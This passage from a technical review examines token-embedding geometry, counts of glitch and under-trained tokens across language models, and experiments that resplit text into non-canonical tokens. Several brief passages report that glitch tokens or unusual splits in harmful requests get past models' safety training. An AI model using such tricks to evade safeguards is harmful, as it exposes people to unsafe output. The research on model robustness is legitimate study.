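Robinson and colleagues find the idea consistent with some of the tokens that fail the fibre-bundle test. "Affect" and "monitor" can each be a noun or a verb, and the fragment "aunder" completes "launder", which can refer to clothes or to money. But the same list includes "Malaysian", "Thankfully" and "donor", which are no more ambiguous than most words. The researchers give no comparison with unflagged tokens, many of which also have several meanings. They also say that rejections are more frequent at larger radii, which they consider consistent with this explanation.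 However, their counts total 13 rejections at smaller radii and 10 at larger ones.

A comparison between Llemma and Mistral also weakens the explanation. According to Robinson and colleagues, the two models have identical vocabularies, yet their lists of irregular tokens share no legible word or fragment. "Monitor" is irregular in Mistral but not in Llemma, although it has the same meanings in both. The researchers conclude that training methods strongly affect the geometry and that prompts containing irregular tokens may not transfer well between models. If many of the rejections are false alarms, the lack of overlap could also be due to chance.

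The irregular tokens are also mostly different from the under-trained ones described earlier. For example, the under-trained tokens "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitrome" are in GPT-2's vocabulary, but neither is on the list of 68 irregular tokens for that model.

### From embeddings to output

To connect the geometry with the model's behaviour, Robinson and colleagues offer a theorem. Suppose the token vectors *T* lie inside a smooth manifold of dimension *d*, in an embedding space of dimension ℓ. The model reads a context of *w* tokens, and an observer collects data on *m* output tokens. If

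$$m > \frac{2wd}{\ell} \quad\text{and}\quad w \ge m,$$

then for "generic" transformers the output contains a topological embedding of $T^w$, the space of all sequences of *w* tokens. This means that the map from inputs to outputs is continuous, never sends two inputs to the same output, and can be continuously reversed. Any singularity in the input would therefore have a counterpart in the output.

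For Mistral, 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 is 96, so an observer needs 97 output tokens, well within the context of 4,096. For GPT-2, 2 × 1,024 × 389 / 768 is about 1,037.3, so an observer needs 1,038 output tokens, 14 more than fit in the context of 1,024.

| Model | *w* | ℓ | *d*, smaller radii | Tokens needed | Condition met? | *d*, larger radii | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1,024 | 768 | 389 | 1,038 | No | 14 | 38 |
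| Llemma 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 | No | 11 | 23 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 48 | 97 | Yes | 6 | 13 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 108 | 217 | Yes | 5 | 11 |

A suitable *m* exists whenever 2*d* is less than ℓ, so context length doesn't affect whether a model passes. GPT-2 narrowly fails because 2*d* is 778 and ℓ is 768. All four models pass with the estimates from larger radii.

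The result therefore depends on the choice of *d*. The researchers use the median of the local dimensions, which is too low for a manifold that has to contain every token, because half the tokens have a higher estimated dimension. Mistral would still pass if *d* were set to its upper quartile, 220, which requires 441 output tokens. Llemma is less clear, because *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (Robinson, Dey and Kushner, 2025) puts its *d* at no more than 28, compared with 4,096 in the table.

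That companion paper also contains the theorem on which the proof relies. The theorem covers prompts in which only the last token varies, and the extension to whole sequences is justified in one sentence. In both theorems, "generic" means that the set of suitable functions contains the intersection of countably many open and dense sets. A set is dense here if every smooth function has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. A property can be generic in this sense and still be absent from every case of practical interest. For example, irrational numbers are generic among the real numbers, but every ordinary floating-point number in a computer is rational. Transformers of a given design are a very small family within the set of all smooth functions, and training selects particular members of that family. The theorem doesn't show that Mistral is one of the generic functions.

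The mathematical model also leaves out token selection. In the theorem, the system feeds its output vector straight back into the context, but a language model first picks a token from the probabilities and then feeds back that token's vector. Picking a token isn't a smooth step, because a tiny change in the probabilities can change the token. The observer in the theorem also has to collect continuous data such as probabilities, whereas someone reading an answer sees only the chosen tokens.

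Even if a trained model satisfies the theorem, its answers aren't necessarily unstable. A topological embedding preserves singularities but is also continuous at them, so a small enough change in the input produces only a small change in the output. The theorem also sets no minimum on how sensitive the output must be to such changes. Preserving the structure of the input can also help the model, since it can't answer two different questions correctly if it treats them as the same. Because a real vocabulary is finite, preserving its topology requires only that different prompts produce different outputs.

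### Whether context removes the irregularity

Robinson and colleagues argue that context can't reliably remove singularities, even though a reader can usually use it to tell whether "monitor" means a screen or an activity. They use a lemma that if *X* and the product *X* × *Y* are both manifolds, then *Y* is too. The product contains every pair of a point from *X* and a point from *Y*, so the product of two lines is a plane. If *T* isn't a manifold but sequences of *w* − 1 tokens form one, the lemma implies that sequences of *w* tokens don't, so singularities that vanish at one length would return at the next.

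The lemma is false. In 1957 R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space by collapsing certain arcs in three-dimensional space to points. The result isn't a manifold, but Bing later proved that its product with a line is topologically the same as ordinary four-dimensional space. Taking the line as *X* and the dogbone space as *Y* therefore gives a counterexample. The mistake in the proof is calling the projection from *X* × *Y* to *Y* a submersion. That term applies to smooth maps between manifolds, so the proof assumes that *Y* is a manifold, which is what it is meant to establish.

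The argument about context no longer has a proof, but its conclusion could still be true. Bing's example is the product of a singular space and a line, whereas the argument concerns products of *T* with itself. A simpler argument covers the kind of irregularity the measurements suggest. If *T* is one-dimensional in some places and two-dimensional in others, then $T^w$ has *w* dimensions in some places and 2*w* in others, so it isn't a manifold of any single dimension, however large *w* is. The neighbour counts and the theorem about outputs don't use the lemma.

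$T^w$ describes the sequence of token vectors before the model's layers combine them. Its singularities don't prevent attention from using the word "screen" to interpret "monitor".

### Evidence from responses

The companion paper comes closest to testing the link between embedding geometry and model behaviour. Robinson, Dey and Kushner gave Llemma each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate prompt and collected 30 response tokens. At each position they recorded the three highest probabilities, ignoring which tokens they belonged to, for a total of 90 numbers per prompt. They used these numbers as coordinates and estimated the local dimension around each prompt token, as they would for an embedding.

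The dimensions they recovered were noisy and biased towards about 10, but broadly matched those of the embeddings at larger radii. Tokens with very few neighbours in the embedding space also had unusually low dimensions in the response data. The researchers conclude that the arrangement of the embeddings strongly affects behaviour and that nearby tokens produce similar responses. The small-scale structure had much less effect, although more than half of the fibre-bundle rejections in the four models occur at small radii.

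This is reasonable evidence that the geometry of the embeddings is detectable in the output, at least when the prompt is a single token. Some responses were odd, such as the long run of zeros produced by a token for the single byte C6. But the experiment compared dimensions and didn't measure whether answers were correct or whether they changed with the wording of the prompt.

Predicting instability from a token's neighbours is also difficult because, in a model with separate input and output tables such as Mistral, the neighbours' input vectors affect a prediction only if those tokens are in the prompt. If someone changed only the input vectors of the tokens around "monitor", the test might give a different result for "monitor", but a prompt containing "monitor" and none of the changed tokens would produce exactly the same next-token probabilities. An irregular neighbourhood therefore can't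 make that prediction unstable by itself. At most, it could be a sign that training has left the model's layers unusually sensitive to the token's own vector.

Robinson and colleagues also expect irregular tokens to make answers vary widely when someone repeats a prompt. But every repetition starts from identical vectors, so the variation comes mainly from the random choice of output tokens. Irregular tokens would increase this variation only if they also made the model less certain what to write next, which the theorem doesn't address.

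The abstract of Robinson and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper still contains the prediction about prompts with equivalent meanings. The paper leaves testing how irregular tokens affect responses to future work, and no one appears to have published such a test. It would need pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a word is a flagged token or an unflagged synonym. The two words would also have to be about equally common, because otherwise a difference in responses could arise from the model having seen one word less often in training.

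## Counting defective tokens in released models

Published counts of defective tokens can differ by a factor of about forty for closely related models. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in Llama 3 8B, while Tang and colleagues reported 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later model with a vocabulary of the same size. Land and Bartolo look for signs of missing training in a model's weights and then test the most suspicious tokens. Tang and colleagues count every token that fails at least one of their tests of repeating, spelling and counting characters, without using the weights.

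### Searching the weights

Land and Bartolo first remove unreachable and partial-character tokens, and then rank the rest by how untrained their vectors look. If a model has separate input and output tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input vector, with the shortest first. If the embeddings are tied, they use the direction that the output vectors of never-correct tokens share. They take tokens that they know to be unused, such as the numbered placeholders many developers reserve for later, and average their vectors to get a reference vector *u*. For a token with output vector $w_i$, they then compute the cosine distance

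$$d_i = 1-\frac{w_i\cdot u}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

If *u* is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) points in the same direction, so it has a distance of 0 and is highly suspect, even though its vector is twice as long as *u*. A token at (4, −3) is at right angles to *u* and has a distance of 1.

Land and Bartolo test the top 2 per cent of tokens in the ranking with three prompts, because the ranking alone doesn't show where the defective tokens end. The first prompt describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and gives about twenty examples using the tested token. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by repeating the phrase. The third is the token written several times in a row. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and Land and Bartolo confirm the tested token as under-trained only if the model gives it a probability below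 1 per cent at every step.

Few well-trained tokens would fail this test by accident, because after twenty repetitions a model should give the correct next token a probability close to 100 per cent. A token with a probability of 2 per cent still passes, even though the model would almost always write something else.

The best evidence for the procedure comes from OLMo v1.7 7B, because Land and Bartolo had counts of how often each token occurs in the model's training text. Their indicators correlated strongly with these counts over ten orders of magnitude. They also ran the three prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens. The model failed on 191, and 175 of these were among the 993 highest-ranked tokens, so testing the top 2 per cent of the vocabulary finds 92 per cent of the failures. About one in six of the top candidates failed, compared with one in 3,000 of the other tokens. The number found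 ranges from 175 to 179 depending on the indicator, and the main results give 178.

More than 800 of the 993 top candidates passed, so a suspicious vector makes failure much more likely but does not guarantee it. No other model had a full check like this, and the 2 per cent cut-off probably works less well for some of them.

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of tested tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
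| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 | 0.5% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 1% |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 637 | 53 | 8% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 62% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

If 83 per cent of the tested tokens fail, many tokens just below the cut-off would probably fail too. The counts for Qwen1.5 32B and Gemma 2B are therefore minimums. Even so, they are 1.6 and 1.2 per cent of the models' vocabularies, above the 0.1 to 1 per cent that Land and Bartolo describe as typical.

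The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, yet the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. Command R has 306 and the larger Command R+ has 75. A larger model may be better at copying a token it has rarely seen, or the models in each pair may have had different training. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the count rises from 20 in Llama2 7B to 32 in Llama2 70B, and from 49 in a smaller GPT-2 model to 67 in a larger one.

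### Where under-trained tokens come from

Reusing another model's tokeniser is one of the clearest sources of defective tokens. GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokeniser but have 200 and 103 confirmed defective tokens, compared with at most 67 in GPT-2 itself. As with OLMo, the likely reason is that the tokeniser and the model were trained on different data. Reuse alone doesn't determine the number, since StableLM2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 all build on the tokeniser of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but have counts ranging from 138 to 2,450. Qwen's developers added about 50,000 tokens to that tokeniser, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid but never appear in normal text.

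Leftover merge fragments are another source of defective tokens, and the text in them can be common. Llama 2's vocabulary contains "gepublic", a fragment of the Dutch word "gepubliceerd" ("published"). Rakuten 7B, a model with extra Japanese vocabulary, has an under-trained token for the last four of the five characters in Waseda University's name.

Some defective tokens come from very narrow sources because BPE counts occurrences regardless of how many documents they come from. Those in GPT-2 include fragments of usernames, such as "RandomRedditor". Land and Bartolo traced several of StarCoder2's long tokens to one document that repeats "Lorem ipsum" filler text to show how long a variable name can be in Java.

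Valid UTF-8 never uses some bytes, so the tokens for those bytes are certain to be untrained. Land and Bartolo use these tokens as references for their indicators. The Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral vocabularies also have byte tokens for basic Latin characters that already have their own tokens, and the tokeniser never uses these duplicates.

Differences in text cleaning may matter more to ordinary users, because people often paste text with tabs and Windows line endings but rarely type "RandomRedditor" by chance. In GPT-2, nearly all the control characters appear untrained, including the tab and the carriage return, which Windows puts at the end of each line. Many of Mistral's under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Yi 9B has tokens such as "nConsequently", which suggests that software turned a line-break code into the letter "n" before the developers built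 the tokeniser.

Land and Bartolo couldn't rank tokens in closed models because companies don't publish the weights, so they asked each model to reformat a list of passwords in Python code and copy every entry exactly. The passwords contained suspect tokens from open models that share a tokeniser, or from published tokeniser files. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o garbled many of them, and Claude 2.1 garbled some. None of the suspect tokens for Claude 2.1 caused errors in Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokeniser. These tests confirm that closed models also have defective tokens, but not how many.

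### Testing every token's behaviour

Li and colleagues started from behaviour. They tested seven models with three different tokenisers, whose vocabularies total 182,517 tokens. Each model had to repeat a token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and give its length. The prompts contained three worked examples and the opening words of the answer. A failure on any of the three tasks put a token among the 7,895 glitch tokens whose responses they sorted. (Their introduction attributes this total to the repetition task alone.)

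They also sorted the tokens themselves into five types by appearance.

| Type | Example | Share in GPT-4 | Share in Llama-2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words joined together | ByPrimaryKey | 3% | 20% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 6% | 27% |
| Symbols only | Brackets and quotation marks | 48% | 5% |
| Letters mixed with symbols | \GeneratedValue | 35% | 2% |
| Contains characters outside basic Latin | réalis | 8% | 46% |

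The differences mostly follow the tokeniser. The types are based on what a token looks like, so they do little to explain why it fails. Li and colleagues don't report how common each type is in the whole vocabulary, so the table can't show whether, for example, tokens with accented letters fail more often than others.

Some of the examples are ordinary words. GPT-3.5 misspelled "hierarchy", Vicuna 13B shortened the German "Werke" to "Werk", and Llama-2-7b-chat gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6. One GPT-4 example is a refusal to repeat an offensive word, which shouldn't count because the study's definition excludes cases where the model objects on safety grounds.

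The study also gives a reason to doubt that most of its glitch tokens are under-trained. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 2 to 3 per cent of all tokens, on average, in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the share in the Alpaca-52k collection was 4.2 per cent. Figures elsewhere in the paper imply that this model has between 1,800 and 2,300 glitch tokens, or 6 to 7 per cent of its vocabulary. The average glitch token is therefore more than half as common in Alpaca-52k as the average token. Tokens that are nearly absent from ordinary text could not produce such a large share, though a few very common ones could produce much of it.

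A clustering test suggests that embeddings explain part of the set of glitch tokens. Li and colleagues divided each model's input vectors into 50 clusters and picked the one nearest the centre of the embedding space. In the smallest GPT-2, 22 per cent of the tokens in that cluster were glitch tokens, compared with 0.5 per cent of a random sample. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the figures were 27 and 6 per cent. Being in the central cluster is therefore a strong indicator of a glitch token in GPT-2 and a weaker one in Llama 2. But most glitch tokens lie outside that cluster, which contained only 41 per cent of GPT-2's and 22 per cent of Llama 2's.

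Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, use a narrower definition. They test only repetition, and a token has to fail with every version of the prompt. Their search relies on entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and highest if every token is equally likely. Wu and colleagues use gradients to find tokens whose embeddings should increase entropy, and test those first. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found 1,164 glitch tokens in 2,000 checks, compared with 935 using Land and Bartolo's ranking. In the AAAI conference version, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that the search outperforms earlier methods across ten models from five families. High entropy can have causes other than poor training, so the search finds failures efficiently but does not show what causes them.

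Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) also used the three-task approach in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, which introduced GlitchQuiz, a test inspired by how people learn language. They say it surpasses existing detection methods. But a longer list of failures is not clear evidence of better detection, because if a glitch token is any token that fails a test, adding tasks or prompts can lengthen the list but never shorten it. Training counts like OLMo's would provide an independent check, but only for failures caused by missing training.

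*GlitchPatch*, which shares several authors with that paper, counts defective tokens with the GlitchQuiz tasks. Each token gets one prompt per task, and the model always writes its most likely answer. The rates range from 11.86 per cent in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50 per cent in Mistral 7B.

### Why the counts differ

The results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 3.1 models show how the count grows as the definition gets broader.

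| Source | Model | What counts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Llama 3 8B | Probability below 1% in every prompt, top 2% tested | 556 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fails to repeat with every prompt, 2,000 tested | 1,164 |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fails to repeat with one prompt | 11,733 |
| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fails to repeat or spell | 16,579 |
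| Tang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Fails to repeat, spell or count | 22,026 |

The spelling and counting tasks account for slightly less than half of the extra tokens that Tang and colleagues count compared with Land and Bartolo. With repetition alone, Tang and colleagues still count 21 times as many tokens.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each team tests repetition. Land and Bartolo show the model many examples and take the best result from three prompts, while Tang and colleagues give it one attempt and require a byte-for-byte match. Land and Bartolo varied their prompts because they noticed that models often repeat a token without the space in front of it, which would fail a byte-for-byte match. Tang and colleagues also include partial-character tokens, which Land and Bartolo leave out, and they test a model with further training to follow instructions,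 which could change how it responds to unusual strings.

The full test on OLMo found only 191 failures, or 0.4 per cent of the tokens, while *GlitchPatch* found that between 7 and 10 per cent of the vocabulary failed the repetition task in the ten models it tested. Limiting the test to the top 2 per cent therefore probably explains little of the difference.

Counts for Llama 2 also show how much prompt wording matters. Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 tokens that Llama-2-7b-chat failed to repeat. Figures from Li and colleagues imply at most 2,300 glitch tokens in the same model, even though their tests also covered spelling and length. Li and colleagues' prompts included worked examples and the start of the answer, which may have made the tasks easier. A glitch rate therefore depends on the model, prompt and scoring rule, so comparing rates from different papers can be very misleading.

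*GlitchPatch* tested all its models on the same tasks, so comparing them avoids this problem. The two Llama models below share a vocabulary, as do the two Gemma models.

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to repeat | 11,733 | 10,049 | 23,464 | 21,740 |
| Repeats but fails to spell | 4,846 | 3,439 | 11,688 | 7,820 |
| Fails only the count | 5,447 | 2,390 | 13,135 | 6,485 |
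| All glitch tokens | 22,026 | 15,878 | 48,287 | 36,045 |

The larger model in each pair has less than half as many tokens that fail only the counting test. The number of tokens that the model fails to repeat drops by 14 per cent in Llama and 7 per cent in Gemma. This suggests that many counting errors reflect the model's general ability, while failures to repeat depend more on the tokens themselves. The models in each pair may differ in more than size, so the comparison is not conclusive.

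Failing to spell a token is weak evidence that the token is defective, because a model can know what a word means and use it correctly without having learned to spell it. GPT-3.5's trouble with "hierarchy" is a real error, and the token's vector may well lack information about its spelling. But the remedy would differ from that for a token the model has never seen, so grouping the two together makes the problem look more uniform than it is.

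Repetition is a better test because the answer is already in the prompt, but a failure to repeat a token does not prove that the model processed the input incorrectly. The model may process the token correctly and still be unable to output it, or it may output a more common form of the word instead.

The overlap between models gives some idea of how stable the lists are. Li and colleagues found 1,070 glitch tokens shared by the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, whose lists were 34 per cent similar. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shared 1,827 tokens, and their lists were 65 per cent similar. If a bad vocabulary entry were enough to cause a failure, the lists for models with the same vocabulary should be much more similar. The differences could come from training or from borderline answers that change easily.

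### Whether glitch tokens cause errors in practical tasks

Tang and colleagues tested the practical harm of glitch tokens by sampling 2,000 from each of five models. For each token, the model had to answer a question about something whose name contained the token, copy a sentence containing it, and complete code that used it in a name. Without any repair, the models failed at least one task on 70.7 per cent of the tokens. Average accuracy was 43.7 per cent on the questions, 39.5 per cent on copying and 52.6 per cent on code.

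These figures are difficult to judge without the error rate for normal tokens on the same tasks, and the paper's appendices don't report it. A model might fail a question because it lacks information about an obscure product, regardless of how the tokeniser splits the name. It might also copy the glitch token correctly but make a mistake in another word. Gemma 4 E4B miscopied 67 per cent of the sentences, although only 49 per cent of its glitch tokens had failed the original repetition test. If the sample is representative, then in at least 18 per cent of cases the model could repeat the token on its own but still got the sentence wrong.

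Two results suggest that the tokens cause many of the errors. First, 29 per cent of the tokens passed all three tasks, whereas the accuracy figures imply that only about 9 per cent would have passed if mistakes on the tasks were unrelated. The errors are therefore concentrated on some tokens. Difficult names could also produce this pattern, but they don't explain why average accuracy rose from 45.2 to 67.8 per cent when Tang and colleagues replaced faulty tokens with others that spell the same text. The questions stayed the same, so a good part of the original error must have come from the tokens. The remaining errors could come from tokens the researchers didn't manage to repair or from hard tasks.

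A glitch token usually doesn't seem to prevent a model from understanding the rest of the sentence. In another experiment, GPT-5.6-Terra wrote sentences that contained a glitch token and questions that depended only on the surrounding words. Three unrepaired models answered 89.4 per cent of these questions correctly. This figure can't serve as the missing baseline for the three practical tasks, because the questions are different from those tasks.

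Claims about safety have the same gap. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the unrepaired models gave unsafe answers to 23.4 per cent on average. They don't report how often the models answered the same requests with a normal token in the same place. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* reports a much higher average of 96.36 per cent for the models it evaluated. The difference suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of models, requests or attack method, so neither number measures the effect of a glitch token alone.

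The closest thing to a comparison with normal input comes from four standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, science questions, arithmetic and programming. Only 1.9 per cent of the benchmark items contained a glitch token. Tang and colleagues report results for the 489 cases in which their repair method would have replaced at least one token. The unrepaired models got 66.1 per cent of these right, compared with the 66.4 per cent expected from their average accuracy on each benchmark, so the glitch tokens made almost no difference overall.

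Accuracy was lower than average on the science and arithmetic items and higher on the programming items, though some of these groups are small. Items with glitch tokens may also be easier or harder for other reasons. Still, the repair changed only 7 of the 489 outcomes, improving five and worsening two. Tang and colleagues explain that the answer to a benchmark question rarely depends on the glitch token. They designed their practical tasks so that the answer nearly always depends on it, so 70.7 per cent is a poor estimate of how often glitch tokens cause errors in everyday use.

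The benchmarks also show that the share of a vocabulary labelled defective is a poor guide to how often people encounter glitch tokens. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up 2 per cent of the tokens in their text collections. At that rate, about 87 per cent of 100-token questions would contain at least one. Tang and colleagues found them in only 1.9 per cent of benchmark items, although they labelled a larger share of the vocabulary as defective. The two teams used different models and different kinds of text, and the benchmarks are mainly in English, so they rarely use tokens from other languages. But the size of the gap suggests that the two lists contain very different tokens. Many of those in *GlitchPatch* must be rare in English text, so a lack of training is a more plausible cause for them than for the common tokens on Li and colleagues' list.

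## Experiments that split the same text into different tokens

Most texts also have non-canonical splits, so researchers can change the token IDs a model receives without changing the text. For example, a typical tokeniser has one token for " cat", but the same four characters could also be split into a space and "cat", or a space, "c" and "at". If the model answers differently when the split changes, the wording and difficulty of the question can't be the reason, because they are the same. Counts of glitch tokens lack this control because an unusual token often stands for an unusual string.

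One limit of these experiments is that other splits are almost always longer than the canonical one, so the model also has more positions to process. Another is that models train almost exclusively on canonical splits. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that the new split is harder for the model, but not that the canonical split was causing errors. Only a split that improves the answers could show that, as some finer splits do on letter and number tasks.

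Most of these experiments resplit the whole prompt. If every substring of " cat" is in the vocabulary, there are eight ways to split it, with an average of 2.5 tokens, and a random choice keeps the canonical token only one time in eight. The tests are therefore much harsher than a prompt with one oddly split word.

### How much accuracy survives

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks without training them further. They split the prompts into random smaller tokens, with every finer split equally likely, and, separately, into single characters. The table gives the share of the canonical score that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems.

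| Model | Score kept, random splits | Score kept, single characters | GSM8K: canonical, random, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3%, 81.2%, 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0%, 70.3%, 66.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9%, 50.8%, 38.1% |

Zheng and colleagues call the effect of random splits small. That is fair for Qwen, but OLMo lost more than a quarter of its score. The averages also understate the damage, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice questions. On the harder part of ARC, a set of mostly four-option science questions, OLMo's score fell from 77.0 to 32.4 per cent when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42 per cent of its original score, but guessing alone would get about 25 per cent of the questions right.

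The models that scored higher with canonical tokenization retained more of their scores with other tokenizations, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also varied how finely they split the text using BPE-dropout, which skips each merge with a chosen probability. Performance generally fell as the splits became finer and the token sequences longer.

Models handle unusual tokens this well only after they have been trained to follow instructions. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, produced garbled output when Zheng and colleagues gave them prompts split into single characters. One reply to a request for a recipe began "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32 per cent of the words in the base models' output were common English words. The researchers then trained a small Llama base model on instructions, which raised this share to 79 per cent. When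 they removed the formatting that separates the instruction from the response, the share was only 7 per cent.

Yet the base models could read the prompt. When the researchers asked models to repeat a word given in an unusual split, correcting any typos, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 90.8 per cent right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0 per cent. The researchers also gave the models a misspelled word in canonical tokens and the correctly spelled word in an unusual split, and asked which was misspelled. The base version scored 48.2 per cent and the instruction-tuned version 55.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

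Zheng and colleagues conclude that both the base and instruction-tuned models recognise the word but process the unusual split as a spelling mistake. The base model then continues in the same style and adds more mistakes, while the instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written. This explanation fits the results well. A control in which both words have canonical tokens would show whether the models can do the second task at all.

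Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, examined how the ability develops. They gave OLMo-2-7B a Wikipedia passage in a non-canonical split, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and measured how well the model predicted the second copy. Without the first copy, the average loss per token was about 2.5, or a typical probability of 8 per cent for the correct token. With it, the loss fell to about 0.06, or a typical probability of 94 per cent. The model could recover almost the entire passage from the non-canonical split. This ability improved gradually over pre-training, the stage that produces a base model.

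For each prompt, Jain and colleagues compared the hidden vector at the last token under the canonical split with the vectors under other splits. The vectors didn't become identical, but their differences shrank during training in the layers they tracked, except the last one, where they grew.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming tasks, OLMo-2 failed more often at every stage of training when prompts were resplit into different tokens than when they kept their canonical ones. Failures fell for both kinds of prompt during training, with a sharp drop when the model learned to follow instructions. Qwen3-8B had the smallest gap between the two, while Gemma and Pythia models had much larger ones. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the models sampled tokens according to their probabilities in the canonical runs but always took the most probable token in the resplit runs.

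An unusual split occasionally leads to a correct program. Jain and colleagues tried 256 alternative splits for each of five HumanEval problems, and 20 of the 1,280 attempts passed the problem's tests. Starting from each of those 20 splits, they merged tokens back together one step at a time, keeping a merge only if the new program also passed. This produced 459 more working splits, all for three of the problems, but never reached the canonical split. The exact split can therefore decide the outcome for a problem at the edge of a model's ability, but so can other small changes. Across repeated attempts, adding typos to the task description solved more HumanEval problems than resplitting did.

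### Larger losses in other languages

English is an easy case because tokenisers and models both learn from a lot of it. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages, with six tasks and three instruction-tuned models. Random splits lowered the average score by 23.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 9.9 per cent in Gemma-3-12B. Splitting the text into single characters lowered it by 41.0, 16.1 and 20.9 per cent respectively.

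In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, the same Llama model lost 12.3 per cent with random splits and 20.6 per cent with single characters, about half as much. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ, but Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar contrast in their own data. With finer splits, Llama's accuracy dropped substantially in German, French and Portuguese, and less in English.

The losses were larger in languages where the canonical split already uses many tokens per word. Ghosh and Jyothi found a similar pattern among English questions from ARC. Among questions with the same result under the canonical split, each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer after resplitting by about two thirds. Neither result shows that the number of tokens is the cause, because languages with many tokens per word tend to have less training text, and English questions with many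 tokens per word probably contain rarer words.

The researchers left nine languages out of the main comparison, including Bengali, Tamil and Armenian, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits them almost into single characters. Resplitting can hardly change the tokens in such text, so this kind of experiment can't measure the harm in the languages that a tokeniser handles worst. A model could appear robust in Tamil because the usual split is already as fine as the alternatives.

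When Ghosh and Jyothi further trained models on varied splits of English text, the models became more robust to such splits in other languages as well. This suggests that much of the loss in performance comes from unfamiliarity with the splits and isn't a fixed consequence of the vocabulary.

The two studies differ on which tasks are affected most. Zheng and colleagues found smaller losses when models wrote a short answer than when they chose an option, and suggested that the canonical tokens of a model's own answer help it recover. Ghosh and Jyothi report that short-answer tasks are more sensitive than multiple-choice ones, but their Gemma results with text split into single characters show the opposite, so the explanation remains unsettled.

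Averages over random splits can also hide particular splits with much larger effects. Ghosh and Jyothi cite 2025 work in which Geh and colleagues searched for and found splits of harmful English requests that get past a model's safety training.

### Edits that leave the word unchanged

Different token sequences for the same text could also cause problems when a model writes. In *Say Anything but This*, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026) bracketed 5 per cent of the words in news articles, skipping very common words such as "the". They asked models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to replace the bracketed words and keep everything else. Over more than 11,000 trials, they found three outcomes: a new word, the old word with the same token IDs, and the old word with different token IDs, which they call a phantom edit.

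In one example, the model wrote "unbelievable" as "un", "bel" and "ievable" (tokens 602, 8145 and 179086), although the word has a single token, 66917. A failure like this could arise because a model writes one token at a time. An instruction to replace the word may make token 66917 less likely, but "un" can keep a high probability because it also begins suitable replacements such as "unlikely". Once the model has written "un", the remaining pieces can follow and spell the old word again.

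Ayoobi and colleagues sort phantom edits into eight types. In the table, ␣ stands for a space and a dot separates tokens.

| Type of change | Original tokens | Tokens in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Leading space dropped from the token | ␣February | February |
| Space becomes a separate token | ␣Guy | ␣·Guy |
| Line break in place of the space | ␣However | line break·However |
| Word split into pieces | unbelievable | un·bel·ievable |
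| Name split differently | Dorm·er | D·orm·er |
| Prefix separated | repaid | re·paid |
| Acronym split | HIV | H·IV |
| Final "s" separated or moved | rights | right·s |

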